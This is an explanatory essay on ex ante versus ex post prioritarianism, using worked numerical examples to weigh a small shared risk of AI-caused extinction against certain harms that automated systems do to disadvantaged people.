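# Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism: ranking a shared AI extinction risk against certain harms to disadvantaged people

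## What does priority to the worse off mean when outcomes are uncertain?

Prioritarianism is the ethical view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Philosophers and welfare economists mostly use it to rank outcomes, meaning full descriptions of how well everyone's life goes, and it is fairly easy to state for that purpose. But the outcome of a policy is seldom known in advance. A government that permits a new technology may know roughly how likely each result is without knowing which will occur, and prioritarians disagree about how to apply their view in such cases. Ex ante prioritarians give priority to people whose prospects are poor, while ex post prioritarians give it to people who end up badly off, whoever they turn out to be. The difference matters in practice when a small risk to everyone competes with a certain harm to a few. One current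 example is the dispute over whether a slight chance that AI will cause human extinction deserves more concern than the certain harm AI does to people who are already disadvantaged.

### The priority view

Derek Parfit gave the view its name in a 1991 lecture. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) borrowed a case from Thomas Nagel in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit set the well-being of the healthy child at 20 and the other at 10 in the city, and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. A utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of well-being, picks the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 for the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child who was worse off, and he called a decision to do so egalitarian.

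Parfit thought the label conflated two ideas. A parent might choose the city because the gap between the children is bad in itself. Or the parent might not care about the gap and hold only that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", which is Parfit's statement of the Priority View. He compared this to how people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

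Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about cases in which a misfortune leaves the better off as badly off as everyone else and nobody gains. Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself must accept that the world has improved in one respect, which prioritarians deny. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection to egalitarianism. Many egalitarians are untroubled by it, but it explains much of the appeal of prioritarianism as an alternative.

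Each unit in Parfit's numbers is a benefit of the same size, so a rise from 99 to 100 does as much for a person as a rise from 9 to 10. Money is different because it usually does more for the poor, which already gives a utilitarian a reason to send it to them. The prioritarian adds a further reason, that each additional unit of well-being matters less morally the more a person already has. Parfit also saw that the people who are worse off at a given moment may not be the ones whose lives go worse as a whole, but he assumed in his examples that they are the same people.

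### Two principles and a function

Parfit never expressed prioritarianism as a formula, but later writers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), by Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, traces the formula to a few principles for ranking outcomes that contain the same people. The formula depends mostly on two of these principles.

Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, an outcome improves when a better-off person loses some well-being and a worse-off person gains exactly that amount, provided the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. For example, if four people have well-being levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5, moving three units from the first to the second gives 7, 5, 25 and 5, which is better. The total is 42 in both cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent, while a prioritarian prefers the second distribution.

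Separability is the principle that when two outcomes differ only for some people, everyone else's level of well-being makes no difference to which outcome is better. Many egalitarian rules violate it. Suppose a rule multiplies the lowest level in a group of three by 3, the middle one by 2 and the highest by 1, then adds the results. A policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, while Rick's level stays the same. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. So whether the policy is an improvement depends on how well off Rick is, even though it doesn't affect him. Parfit made a similar complaint against average utilitarianism, under which whether to have a child could depend on research into the well-being of the ancient Egyptians. Some egalitarians accept this dependence because they think fairness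 is a comparison between people. Prioritarians consider it an error, and avoiding it also has the practical benefit that one can assess a harm to a few people without first finding out how the rest of the world lives.

Add a technical condition (very small changes in people's levels never flip a strict ranking) and two modest assumptions, that it is better if someone gains and nobody loses, and that it makes no difference which person occupies which level. Only one kind of ranking then survives. It gives each outcome the score

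f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_N),

where w₁ is the first person's level of well-being over a whole life, N is the number of people, and f is a weighting function that always rises as well-being rises but rises ever more slowly. Mathematicians call such a function strictly increasing and strictly concave.

If f is the square root, lifting someone from 20 to 30 raises f from 4.47 to 5.48, a gain of 1.01. Lifting someone from 70 to 80 raises it from 8.37 to 8.94, a gain of 0.58. The ten units therefore count about 1.7 times as much for the worse-off person. With the logarithm the ratio is about 3.0, and with −1/x it is about 9.3. The faster the weight falls as well-being rises, the more curvature f has. The principles above don't settle how much curvature it should have, and Parfit left that to judgement.

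The choice of function matters even in Parfit's original case. With the square root, the city scores 7.63 and the suburb 8.00, so a mild prioritarian agrees with the utilitarian that the family should move to the suburb. The logarithm gives the same answer. Of these three functions, only −1/x ranks the city higher, and only narrowly, at −0.150 against −0.151. Parfit warned that his figures were more precise than the facts they stood for, so one should not rely on them too heavily. Still, on those figures, a reader who feels sure that the family belongs in the city is committed to rather strong priority for the worse off.

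### Averaging before or after weighting

Under uncertainty, an option is a prospect, meaning a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A person's expected well-being is the average of the levels they might reach, weighted by probability. E denotes an average weighted in this way. The two versions of prioritarianism score a prospect as follows.

Ex ante: f(E[w₁]) + f(E[w₂]) + … + f(E[w_N])

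Ex post: E[f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_N)]

An ex ante prioritarian calculates each person's expected wellbeing, applies f to it, and then adds over people. An ex post prioritarian applies f to each person's wellbeing in each possible outcome, adds over people, and then averages over outcomes. Since the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the ex post score can also be written E[f(w₁)] + E[f(w₂)] + … + E[f(w_N)]. This differs from the first formula only in applying f to the wellbeing levels a person might have, rather than to their average. The two formulas coincide when nothing is uncertain. They would also rank prospects identically if f were a straight line, as it is for utilitarians, who therefore don't have to choose between them.

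Suppose one person can have either a certain well-being of 49 or a fair coin flip that gives her 100 on heads and 4 on tails. Her expected well-being from the flip is 52. Ex ante priority takes the square root of expected well-being, so it favours the flip, because 52 has a larger root than 49. Ex post priority takes the square root of well-being in each outcome and then averages the results. This makes the flip worth 6, the average of 10 and 2, and the certain option worth 7, so ex post priority favours the certain option.

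A root of 6 corresponds to a level of 36, well below the coin's expected level of 52, so the ex post prioritarian would rather see her at 37 for certain than let her toss the coin. A more curved f widens the gap, making the coin equivalent to a certain level of 20 with the logarithm and only about 7.7 with −1/x. On the ex ante formula, the coin is equivalent to a certain level of 52 under all of these functions, because f does not affect how the options rank when only one person is involved. Ex post priority therefore implies an aversion to risks in a person's well-being, even when there is nobody else to compare her with.

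Adler and Sanchirico (2006) point out in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that both methods are for choosing while the outcome is still uncertain, so "ex post" does not mean judging with hindsight. They illustrate the contrast with two equally well-off people, Janet and John. One policy gives 900 units of well-being to one of them, chosen by a fair lottery. Another gives each of them 400 units for certain. To get definite scores, suppose that both start from zero and f is the square root. Ex ante, the first policy scores about 42.4, which is twice the square root of the 450 units each person can expect, and the second scores 40. Ex post, the first policy scores 30, because either way one person ends up with 900 units and the other with zero, while the second still scores 40. The first policy ranks higher ex ante because that formula gives considerable weight to each person's equal chance of getting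 the 900 units, and the ex post formula gives that chance no weight.

### What Harsanyi's theorem forces prioritarians to give up

Ex post priority rejects the policy that gives both Janet and John higher expected well-being. It therefore violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives everyone higher expected well-being. Many people find this principle almost undeniable, since nobody seems to have a complaint against the option it favors. A fuller version also favors options that raise some people's expected well-being and lower nobody's, and it counts two options as equally good when each person has the same expected well-being under both.

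The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, combined a version of ex ante Pareto with expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. On that account, one can assign every outcome a number, its utility, and a prospect is exactly as good as the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If this holds both for how good prospects are for each individual and for how good they are for society, then ex ante Pareto implies that the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

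The proof can look like a mathematical trick. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, bring out the idea with two people, Ann and Bob, who may each receive something good or something poor. In one prospect a coin toss gives both of them the good thing or both the poor thing. In another the toss gives the good thing to one and the poor thing to the other. Ann has an even chance of the good thing in either prospect, and so has Bob, so by ex ante Pareto the prospects are equally good. If V stands for the social value of an outcome, with Ann's lot written first, expected-utility theory turns this into an equation:

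½V(good, good) + ½V(poor, poor) = ½V(good, poor) + ½V(poor, good).

If we set V(poor, poor) to zero and double both sides, the value of both people getting the good thing equals the value of Ann alone getting it plus the value of Bob alone getting it. Social value therefore can't depend on how the two benefits combine. If it also makes no difference who occupies which position, the weights on Ann and Bob are equal.

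Whether this suits a prioritarian, who also adds things up, depends on what a utility measures. Most writers on moral choice under uncertainty accept what John Broome named Bernoulli's hypothesis: one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it offers at least as much expected well-being. If so, a person's utility is just that person's well-being, up to a choice of scale, and society must add up plain well-being, as utilitarians do, without applying a concave f.

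A prioritarian who keeps Bernoulli's hypothesis must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's other premises. In an example of this choice, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlie and Dave face either a gamble on a fair coin or a sure well-being level of 49 each.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, Carlie | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Gamble, Dave | 20 | 80 | 50 |
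| Sure option, each person | 49 | 49 | 49 |

If f is the square root, an outcome with one person at 80 and the other at 20 scores 13.4, and an outcome with both at 49 scores 14. The sure option therefore has the better outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails, yet Carlie and Dave both expect more from the gamble (50 rather than 49). An ex post prioritarian chooses the sure option and violates ex ante Pareto. An ex ante prioritarian satisfies ex ante Pareto by choosing the gamble, which scores 14.1 against 14. But this choice gives up expected-utility reasoning for society, because an option whose outcome is worse however the coin lands can't have a higher average outcome value. Another choice of f would change the numbers, but for any concave f, some sure level just under 50 creates the same conflict.

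Both losses are significant. It is strange to prefer an option that is certain to turn out worse by one's own ranking of outcomes. It is also strange to tell two people that a choice is for the best when each has reason to want the other option.

### Who defended what

Much of the early debate replied to Broome, who had used a Harsanyi-style theorem to argue that the priority view could not be a real rival to utilitarianism. Wlodek Rabinowicz answered him in *Prioritarianism and uncertainty* (2001) and *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002). He advised prioritarians to keep Bernoulli's hypothesis and to deny that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for everyone. On his account, priority weights belong to the moral assessment of a prospect, not to a person's assessment of what is good for herself, so the two assessments can differ without contradiction. Adler and Sanchirico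 also favored the ex post approach, while conceding that the conclusion is counterintuitive, and showed that any rule with a concern for equality, prioritarian or otherwise, violates ex ante Pareto in some cases when applied ex post. The economist Marc Fleurbaey developed a third version, the expected equally distributed equivalent, which scores each outcome by the equal level of well-being that would be just as good and then averages those levels.

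Bernoulli's hypothesis can be doubted. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure well-being. Greaves (2016) revisits this debate in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Perhaps a coin toss between 100 and 4 is worse for a person than a certain 49, because a possible loss of well-being matters more to her own good than an equal chance of an equal gain. "Better for a person" would then no longer mean higher expected well-being, and if the function that describes this caution is the same as f, the ex post formula satisfies ex ante Pareto. But the priority weight would then match a fact about what is good for one person taken alone, whereas Parfit's thought was that benefits of equal size to different people differ in moral importance.

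In *The Priority View*, David McCarthy distinguishes a scale of well-being built from judgements about how large one difference in well-being is compared with another from a scale built from judgements about gambles. The two scales need not agree, and he cites evidence that they do not where people's preferences are concerned. The same ranking of outcomes could then be utilitarian on one scale and prioritarian on the other, which makes the intuitive appeal of Pigou–Dalton hard to trust. McCarthy prefers to define the priority view through risk, without any units of well-being, and he concludes that the view so defined is false. Adler and Holtug would reply that we should fix the measure of well-being independently, before asking how much moral weight to give it. That reply is fair, but prioritarians still have to explain what that measure is.

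Holtug declines to choose between the formulas. He holds that choices are better or worse according to their actual outcomes, whatever the chances looked like beforehand. He treats how to decide when the outcome is unknown as a separate, largely empirical question. The answer depends on which procedure would best bring about outcomes that rank high on the prioritarian scale, and that procedure may sometimes be to maximise the ex post score.

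## Which AI dangers are being compared?

The present dispute began in May 2023, when more than a hundred professors of AI, together with other scholars and some company executives, signed a short public statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied on 30 May, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that existing systems "are already causing much more concentrated harm" and that society could start to reduce it now. They believed that most signatories expected runaway AI to require a scientific advance nobody could foresee, and concluded that the more urgent harms should come first. They also feared that rules against rogue AI would entrench the companies whose leaders had signed.

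Brauner and Chan (2023) answered on 10 August in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Both had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, and the complaint they heard most often was that it distracted people from present harms. They held that "both problems share a common core": developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition pushes firms to deploy them without enough checks.

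Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) repeated the complaint in *AI and the falling sky*, arguing that existential risk makes such good headlines that it "diverts attention" from immediate threats. They were especially concerned about historically disadvantaged groups. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. They wrote that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". They objected mainly to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of disaster, multiplied by a virtually infinite number of future generations, outweighs any harm confined to the present. This objection does not apply to a prioritarian who compares the two dangers only for people alive today. Their further complaint, that such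 calculations leave no room for rights, also applies to prioritarian calculations.

Neither camp dismisses the other's concern, but they disagree about how much each danger should count. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, Jecker and colleagues want extinction risk considered alongside other problems, and Brauner and Chan describe discrimination and human rights abuses before discussing extinction.

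The dispute resumed in September 2026, when an employee of the AI company Anthropic resigned and accused it of reckless development. A researcher still at the company then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that constant talk of the end of the world had made matters worse. Branko Marcetic argued in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that the damage is visible without waiting for a catastrophe. The new warning matters to the 2023 argument because Lazar and colleagues had relied on runaway AI being some way off, and if the danger falls within ten years, it is urgent too.

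### People whom automated systems have already harmed

Brauner and Chan take their main example from the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on AI risk profiles and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments of childcare benefit. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority scored applications with a self-learning model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who reviewed high-scoring files did not know why the model had picked them. But the model only selected people for scrutiny, and much of the harm came from the authority's practice of reclaiming a whole year's benefit over small paperwork errors. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

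Australia's "Robodebt" scheme often comes up in the same discussions, though it used simple automation rather than AI in the usual sense. The government averaged each benefit claimant's yearly income across the year and demanded money from people whose fortnightly reports did not match, so anyone with irregular work could appear to owe a debt. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

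An algorithm widely used in American hospitals was meant to identify the patients who most needed extra care, but it predicted their future costs instead. Because hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them as less needy than equally sick white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures indicate how many people the algorithm passed over, but they don't measure how much worse their lives went as a result.

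Some of the people harmed worked on the AI systems. Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. They took home less than two dollars an hour, and the four he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Four interviews cannot establish how common such injuries are. Of all these cases, though, this one comes closest to the prioritarian's central concern, a serious loss to people who already had little.

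### How likely is extinction?

The largest body of expert opinion comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the 1,321 answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The median hardly depended on the exact wording. Three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5% and the other had a median of 10%, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey.

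These figures combine the probability of human extinction with that of human disempowerment, which people might survive, perhaps quite comfortably. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey from May and June 2026, focuses on deaths. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, or roughly 800 million at today's population. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe.

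| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Extinction within the same five years would meet the definition, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a higher probability than these figures. Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold for harm. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked instead about an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert's answer was 62%.

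Forecasters also disagree deeply, which medians do not show. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and domain experts who held opposed views. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, recently gave a figure of 10% to 20%, but he added that anyone who offers such estimates is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

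Some critics conclude that estimates of the extinction risk are worthless. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support them, and Loi and colleagues point out that they are personal judgements, unlike the observed frequencies of coin flips. That is true and a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at zero, which would also be a personal judgement.

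O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, think that probability questions mask the uncertainty and diversity of researchers' views. In mid-2024 they instead used an open question to ask researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% of the 4,260 researchers in their sample named existential risk, though some of the worries about alignment and control, counted separately at 4%, may concern the same danger. Malicious use came first at about 11%, and bias and inequality drew about 4% each. These results are compatible with the 5% median, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something she sees every day.

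### Four contrasts

Suppose that all eight billion people alive have a lifetime well-being level of 70, and that there is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, which would cut their lives short and leave them at 35. The other danger is a certain harm that would lower a few disadvantaged people from 30 to 20. None of these numbers is an estimate, and the eight billion exclude the few disadvantaged people to keep the arithmetic simple.

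One in a million is far below the experts' figures, but those figures describe the total risk, which a single decision seldom changes by much. If the total were 5%, a policy that removed one fifty-thousandth of it would lower the risk by one in a million. Even a risk this small amounts to 8,000 expected deaths (the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of people who would die).

People in this debate tend to picture present harms as certain, concentrated, near in time and borne by the badly off, and extinction as the opposite in each respect. These contrasts need not occur together, and only some of them matter to a prioritarian.

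Ex ante and ex post priority agree whenever nothing is uncertain, so certainty matters most to the choice between them. But present harms are certain only in a limited sense. We can be sure that automated systems will wrongly accuse somebody next year, but we don't know whom. Whether it matters that the victims can't yet be identified is a separate question.

The contrast between concentrated and spread-out harm depends on whether the harm is assessed before or after the outcome is known. Before, the extinction risk lowers each person's expected well-being by 0.000035 units, which is trivial compared with the 10 units that each disadvantaged person loses. But if extinction occurs, each person loses 35 units. A small risk of a large loss for everyone is therefore quite different from a small harm done to everyone, such as slightly worse customer service.

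A prioritarian who judges whole lives gives no weight to timing itself. Losing ten units of well-being in 2035 is as bad as losing ten in 2027 if the person ends up with the same lifetime well-being. A later danger may leave more time for prevention, which is a practical reason to act differently. It may also affect people not yet born, whose case needs separate treatment.

Prioritarians by definition care about the contrast between the badly off and the well off, but it doesn't neatly separate the two dangers. Extinction would kill the poor along with the rich, and belonging to a disadvantaged group doesn't settle how well a particular person's life goes. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man with a steady job and a family, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. He suffered a grave injustice,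 but his lifetime well-being may have been well above average. In the illustrative case, the victims of extinction end at 35, which is still higher than the disadvantaged people's level of 30 before anything happens to them. That comparison depends on using one figure for everybody. A child who died at five would probably end up far below 35, so a more realistic case would place many victims of extinction among the worst off.

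### Do the two concerns compete?

The two dangers need ranking only if attending to one takes something away from the other. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether this happens with public attention. It reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Each treatment group saw five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

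Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which respondents in every group considered more likely than existential ones. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This would suggest that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The larger third study found an increase of 0.11 points, which was also not significant.

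The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating these experiments as showing that the distraction claim is untrue, because Hoes and Gilardi measured only opinions. Years of coverage may change what legislators and foundations do even if a few headlines don't change readers' opinions. There is also some reason to doubt that extinction dominates public attention, since Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI more effectively.

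It is harder to assess whether the two dangers compete for money. Loi and colleagues note that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This shows competition only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to people harmed by present systems. A donor worried about extinction might instead have paid for work on pandemics. Within a fixed budget for AI policy, the two dangers do compete, because each grant leaves less for the others.

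In law, the answer depends on the measure. Brauner and Chan recommend independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions. Either might have caught the hospital algorithm's faulty measure of need, and might also catch a more dangerous fault in a future system. Lazar and colleagues, despite their criticism, also want institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones. But Brauner and Chan also propose that governments monitor large uses of computing power. That would not have helped the Dutch parents, because a model that scores benefit claims needs little computing power. A legislature can adopt both kinds of rule, but the agency that enforces them has a limited number of inspectors, and time they spend at AI laboratories is time they can't spend at benefits offices.

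## Which version gives more weight to a small extinction risk?

Ex post priority gives a small extinction risk more weight than ex ante priority does, for every weighting function f that a prioritarian could accept. The size of the difference depends on the curvature of f and on who would die.

The illustrative numbers given earlier are enough to answer this question, and they form the reference case. A government can either remove a one-in-a-million chance that extinction lowers eight billion people from 70 to 35, or protect some disadvantaged people who would otherwise certainly fall from 30 to 20. Only people now alive count, and the government knows the names of the people it could protect.

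Leaving out future people can be reasonable, because the risk to people now alive may be large enough to matter by itself. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. Using published estimates, they calculate that the average American now alive has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within ten years. But they use standard cost-benefit analysis, which values a benefit by what people would pay for it and gives no priority to the worse off, so a prioritarian has to redo the calculation.

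### Why the ex post weight is larger

A named person's fall from 30 to 20 is certain, so both versions count it as a loss of f(30) − f(20). Any difference in their rankings must come from the extinction risk.

Let a be a person's level without extinction, b the level at which extinction would leave her, and p the probability of extinction. Ex ante, the risk lowers her expected well-being from a to a − p(a − b), which in the reference case means from 70 to 69.999965. For so small a drop, the change in f is almost exactly the size of the drop multiplied by f′(a), the slope of f at level a. This slope measures how much one more unit of well-being counts for someone at that level. Ex post, she has a probability p of falling all the way from a to b. Her losses on the two versions are therefore:

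Ex ante: p · f′(a) · (a − b)

Ex post: p · [f(a) − f(b)]

The ex post loss is larger for every concave f because each unit lost in the fall from 70 to 35 leaves the person slightly worse off, so the next unit counts for slightly more. Ex post priority adds up the 35 units at these rising weights. Ex ante priority gives all 35 units the weight that applies at level 70, which is the lowest weight in the fall. At level 35, a further unit counts 1.4 times as much as the first with the square root, twice as much with the logarithm and four times as much with −1/x.

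An ex ante prioritarian sees eight billion well-off people whose prospects have become very slightly worse. None of them has poor prospects, so none has a claim to special concern. An ex post prioritarian considers the outcome in which extinction happens, where eight billion people's lives have gone much worse than they might have. She gives that outcome only a millionth of the total weight, but she counts the losses in it as losses to people who end up at 35.

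Economists already use the same two expressions for ordinary risks of death. In *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) ask how much social value a policy adds per unit increase in one person's chance of survival. In their simplest model, a person has one level of well-being if she survives a given period and a lower one if she dies. For a utilitarian, the value of reducing her risk is the difference between these levels. For an ex post prioritarian, it is the difference between the levels after applying f to each. For an ex ante prioritarian, it is the utilitarian value multiplied by the slope of f at her expected well-being. All three formulas hold regardless of how different people's deaths are correlated, so 8,000 expected deaths have the same weight whether they come from one shared catastrophe or thousands of separate accidents, which some people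 find unacceptable.

In the last of these formulas, the ex ante weight, unlike the ex post weight, depends on how much danger a person is already in, because danger lowers her expected well-being. If the total extinction risk is 5% before a policy lowers it by one in a million, everyone's expected level is 68.25 instead of 70, and the ex ante weight of the reduction is higher by about 1% with the square root, 3% with the logarithm and 5% with −1/x. These corrections are small enough to ignore.

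When the background risk of extinction is above a threshold between 54% and 59%, depending on which of the three functions one uses, ex ante priority gives a further small reduction more weight than ex post priority does. This is because both versions assign the same value, f(70) − f(35) per person, to going from certain extinction to certain survival. Ex post priority values every percentage point of that change equally, while ex ante priority values a percentage point less when extinction is unlikely and more when it is nearly certain. Even the worried forecasters mentioned earlier put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, which is well within the range where the ex post weight is larger.

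### How many harms equal the extinction risk

With the logarithm, one expected death has a weight of ln 70 − ln 35 = 0.693 ex post and 35/70 = 0.5 ex ante. One certain harm has a weight of ln 30 − ln 20 = 0.405 in both versions. An expected death therefore equals 1.71 harms ex post and 1.23 harms ex ante. Multiplying each figure by the 8,000 expected deaths gives the number of harms that would balance the whole risk. The table repeats this calculation for the other functions. Its last two columns give the exchange rate, which is the number of expected deaths from extinction that have the same moral weight as one certain harm.

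| | Harms equal to the risk, ex post | Harms equal to the risk, ex ante | Exchange rate, ex post | Exchange rate, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 28,000 | 28,000 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Square root | 19,500 | 16,650 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Logarithm | 13,680 | 9,870 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| −1/x | 6,860 | 3,430 | 1.17 | 2.33 |

Both versions favour the present victims more than utilitarianism does. The harm lowers the victims' wellbeing from 30 to 20, while extinction lowers people's wellbeing from 70 to 35, and prioritarians give more weight to losses lower on the scale. This holds for any concave f, as long as extinction leaves people above the level at which the disadvantaged start.

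Curvature matters more here than the choice between the two versions. Going from ex post to ex ante priority lowers the number of harms needed to outweigh the extinction risk by 15% with the square root and by half with −1/x. Going from the square root to −1/x divides that number by nearly three on the ex post version and by nearly five on the ex ante version. Suppose an automated benefits system will do the harm to 12,000 named people, and the government can either prevent this or remove the extinction risk. On both versions, the government should remove the extinction risk if we use the square root, and protect the 12,000 if we use −1/x. The versions disagree only with the logarithm, because 12,000 is below the ex post threshold of 13,680 but above the ex ante threshold of 9,870. Two prioritarians who disagree about AI policy may therefore agree about how to handle uncertainty and disagree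 only about how much priority the worse off should have.

The number of people affected also matters. A disadvantaged person has a far stronger claim than any one other person exposed to the extinction risk. On the ex ante version with −1/x, her harm outweighs the extinction risk to 2.3 million other people combined. But that risk falls on eight billion people, and both versions add up small losses without limit. So if only a few disadvantaged people would be harmed, as in the reference case, removing the extinction risk comes out better in every row of the table. Anyone who thinks that no number of tiny risks could outweigh one person's serious and certain loss has to reject this adding-up, and therefore both versions of prioritarianism.

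Under each version, the number of harms rises in proportion to the probability, so a policy that lowered the risk by one in 100,000 instead of one in a million would be worth ten times as many harms, or about 34,300 even on the version least favourable to it. The exchange rates would stay the same, which makes them more useful than the totals when people disagree about the probability.

### The young

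The reference case assigns every victim of extinction a level of 35, but a newborn who died would have had almost no life. Her level might be 1 if she dies and 70 if she lives. With −1/x, one expected death like hers counts as much as about 59 harms ex post, compared with 0.86 for a person left at 35. Ex ante, it counts as much as only 0.84 harms, so the ex post weight is 70 times as large.

With −1/x, the ratio of the ex post weight to the ex ante weight is always a/b, which is 70/1 for the newborn and grows without limit as b approaches zero. With the square root, the ratio can never exceed 2, and for the newborn it is 1.8. With the logarithm, the newborn's ratio is 4.3.

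Ex ante priority also counts the newborn's death for more than an adult's in this example, but only about twice as much. She would lose 69 units and the adult 35, and each unit gets the same weight because both have an expected level of 70. How badly off she would be if she died affects the ex ante calculation only through the size of her loss.

A small share of infants can therefore change the ex post total greatly. If one person in twenty were a newborn of this kind and the rest were as in the reference case, the extinction risk would count as much as about 30,200 harms on the ex post version with −1/x, which gives strong priority to the worse off. The utilitarian figure would be 29,360, so this version would now give the risk slightly more weight than utilitarianism does. The ex ante figure would rise only from 3,430 to about 3,600.

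*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) uses a more careful economic model of age, which divides life into periods and gives each person a chance of surviving each one. It discusses an example from the philosopher Greg Bognar in which a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70, either of whom would live ten more years with it. A utilitarian is indifferent if the ten years would be equally good. Both kinds of prioritarian give the drug to the 20-year-old. Ex post prioritarians do so because dying at 20 leaves a person with a much worse life than dying at 70 does. Ex ante prioritarians do so because the younger patient has the lower expected lifetime well-being, since the older one has already lived through years that the younger one may never reach. The reference case, where everyone expects to reach 70, lacks this ex ante effect. Adding it would somewhat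 raise the ex ante weight of young people's deaths.

### The rich and the poor

A poor person might have a lifetime wellbeing of 30 if she lives and 15 if she dies, while a better-off person might have 70 if he lives and 35 if he dies. Death halves each person's wellbeing, but the poor person loses 15 units and the better-off person loses 35. A utilitarian therefore treats the poor person's death as 43% as bad as the better-off person's, which many people find offensive.

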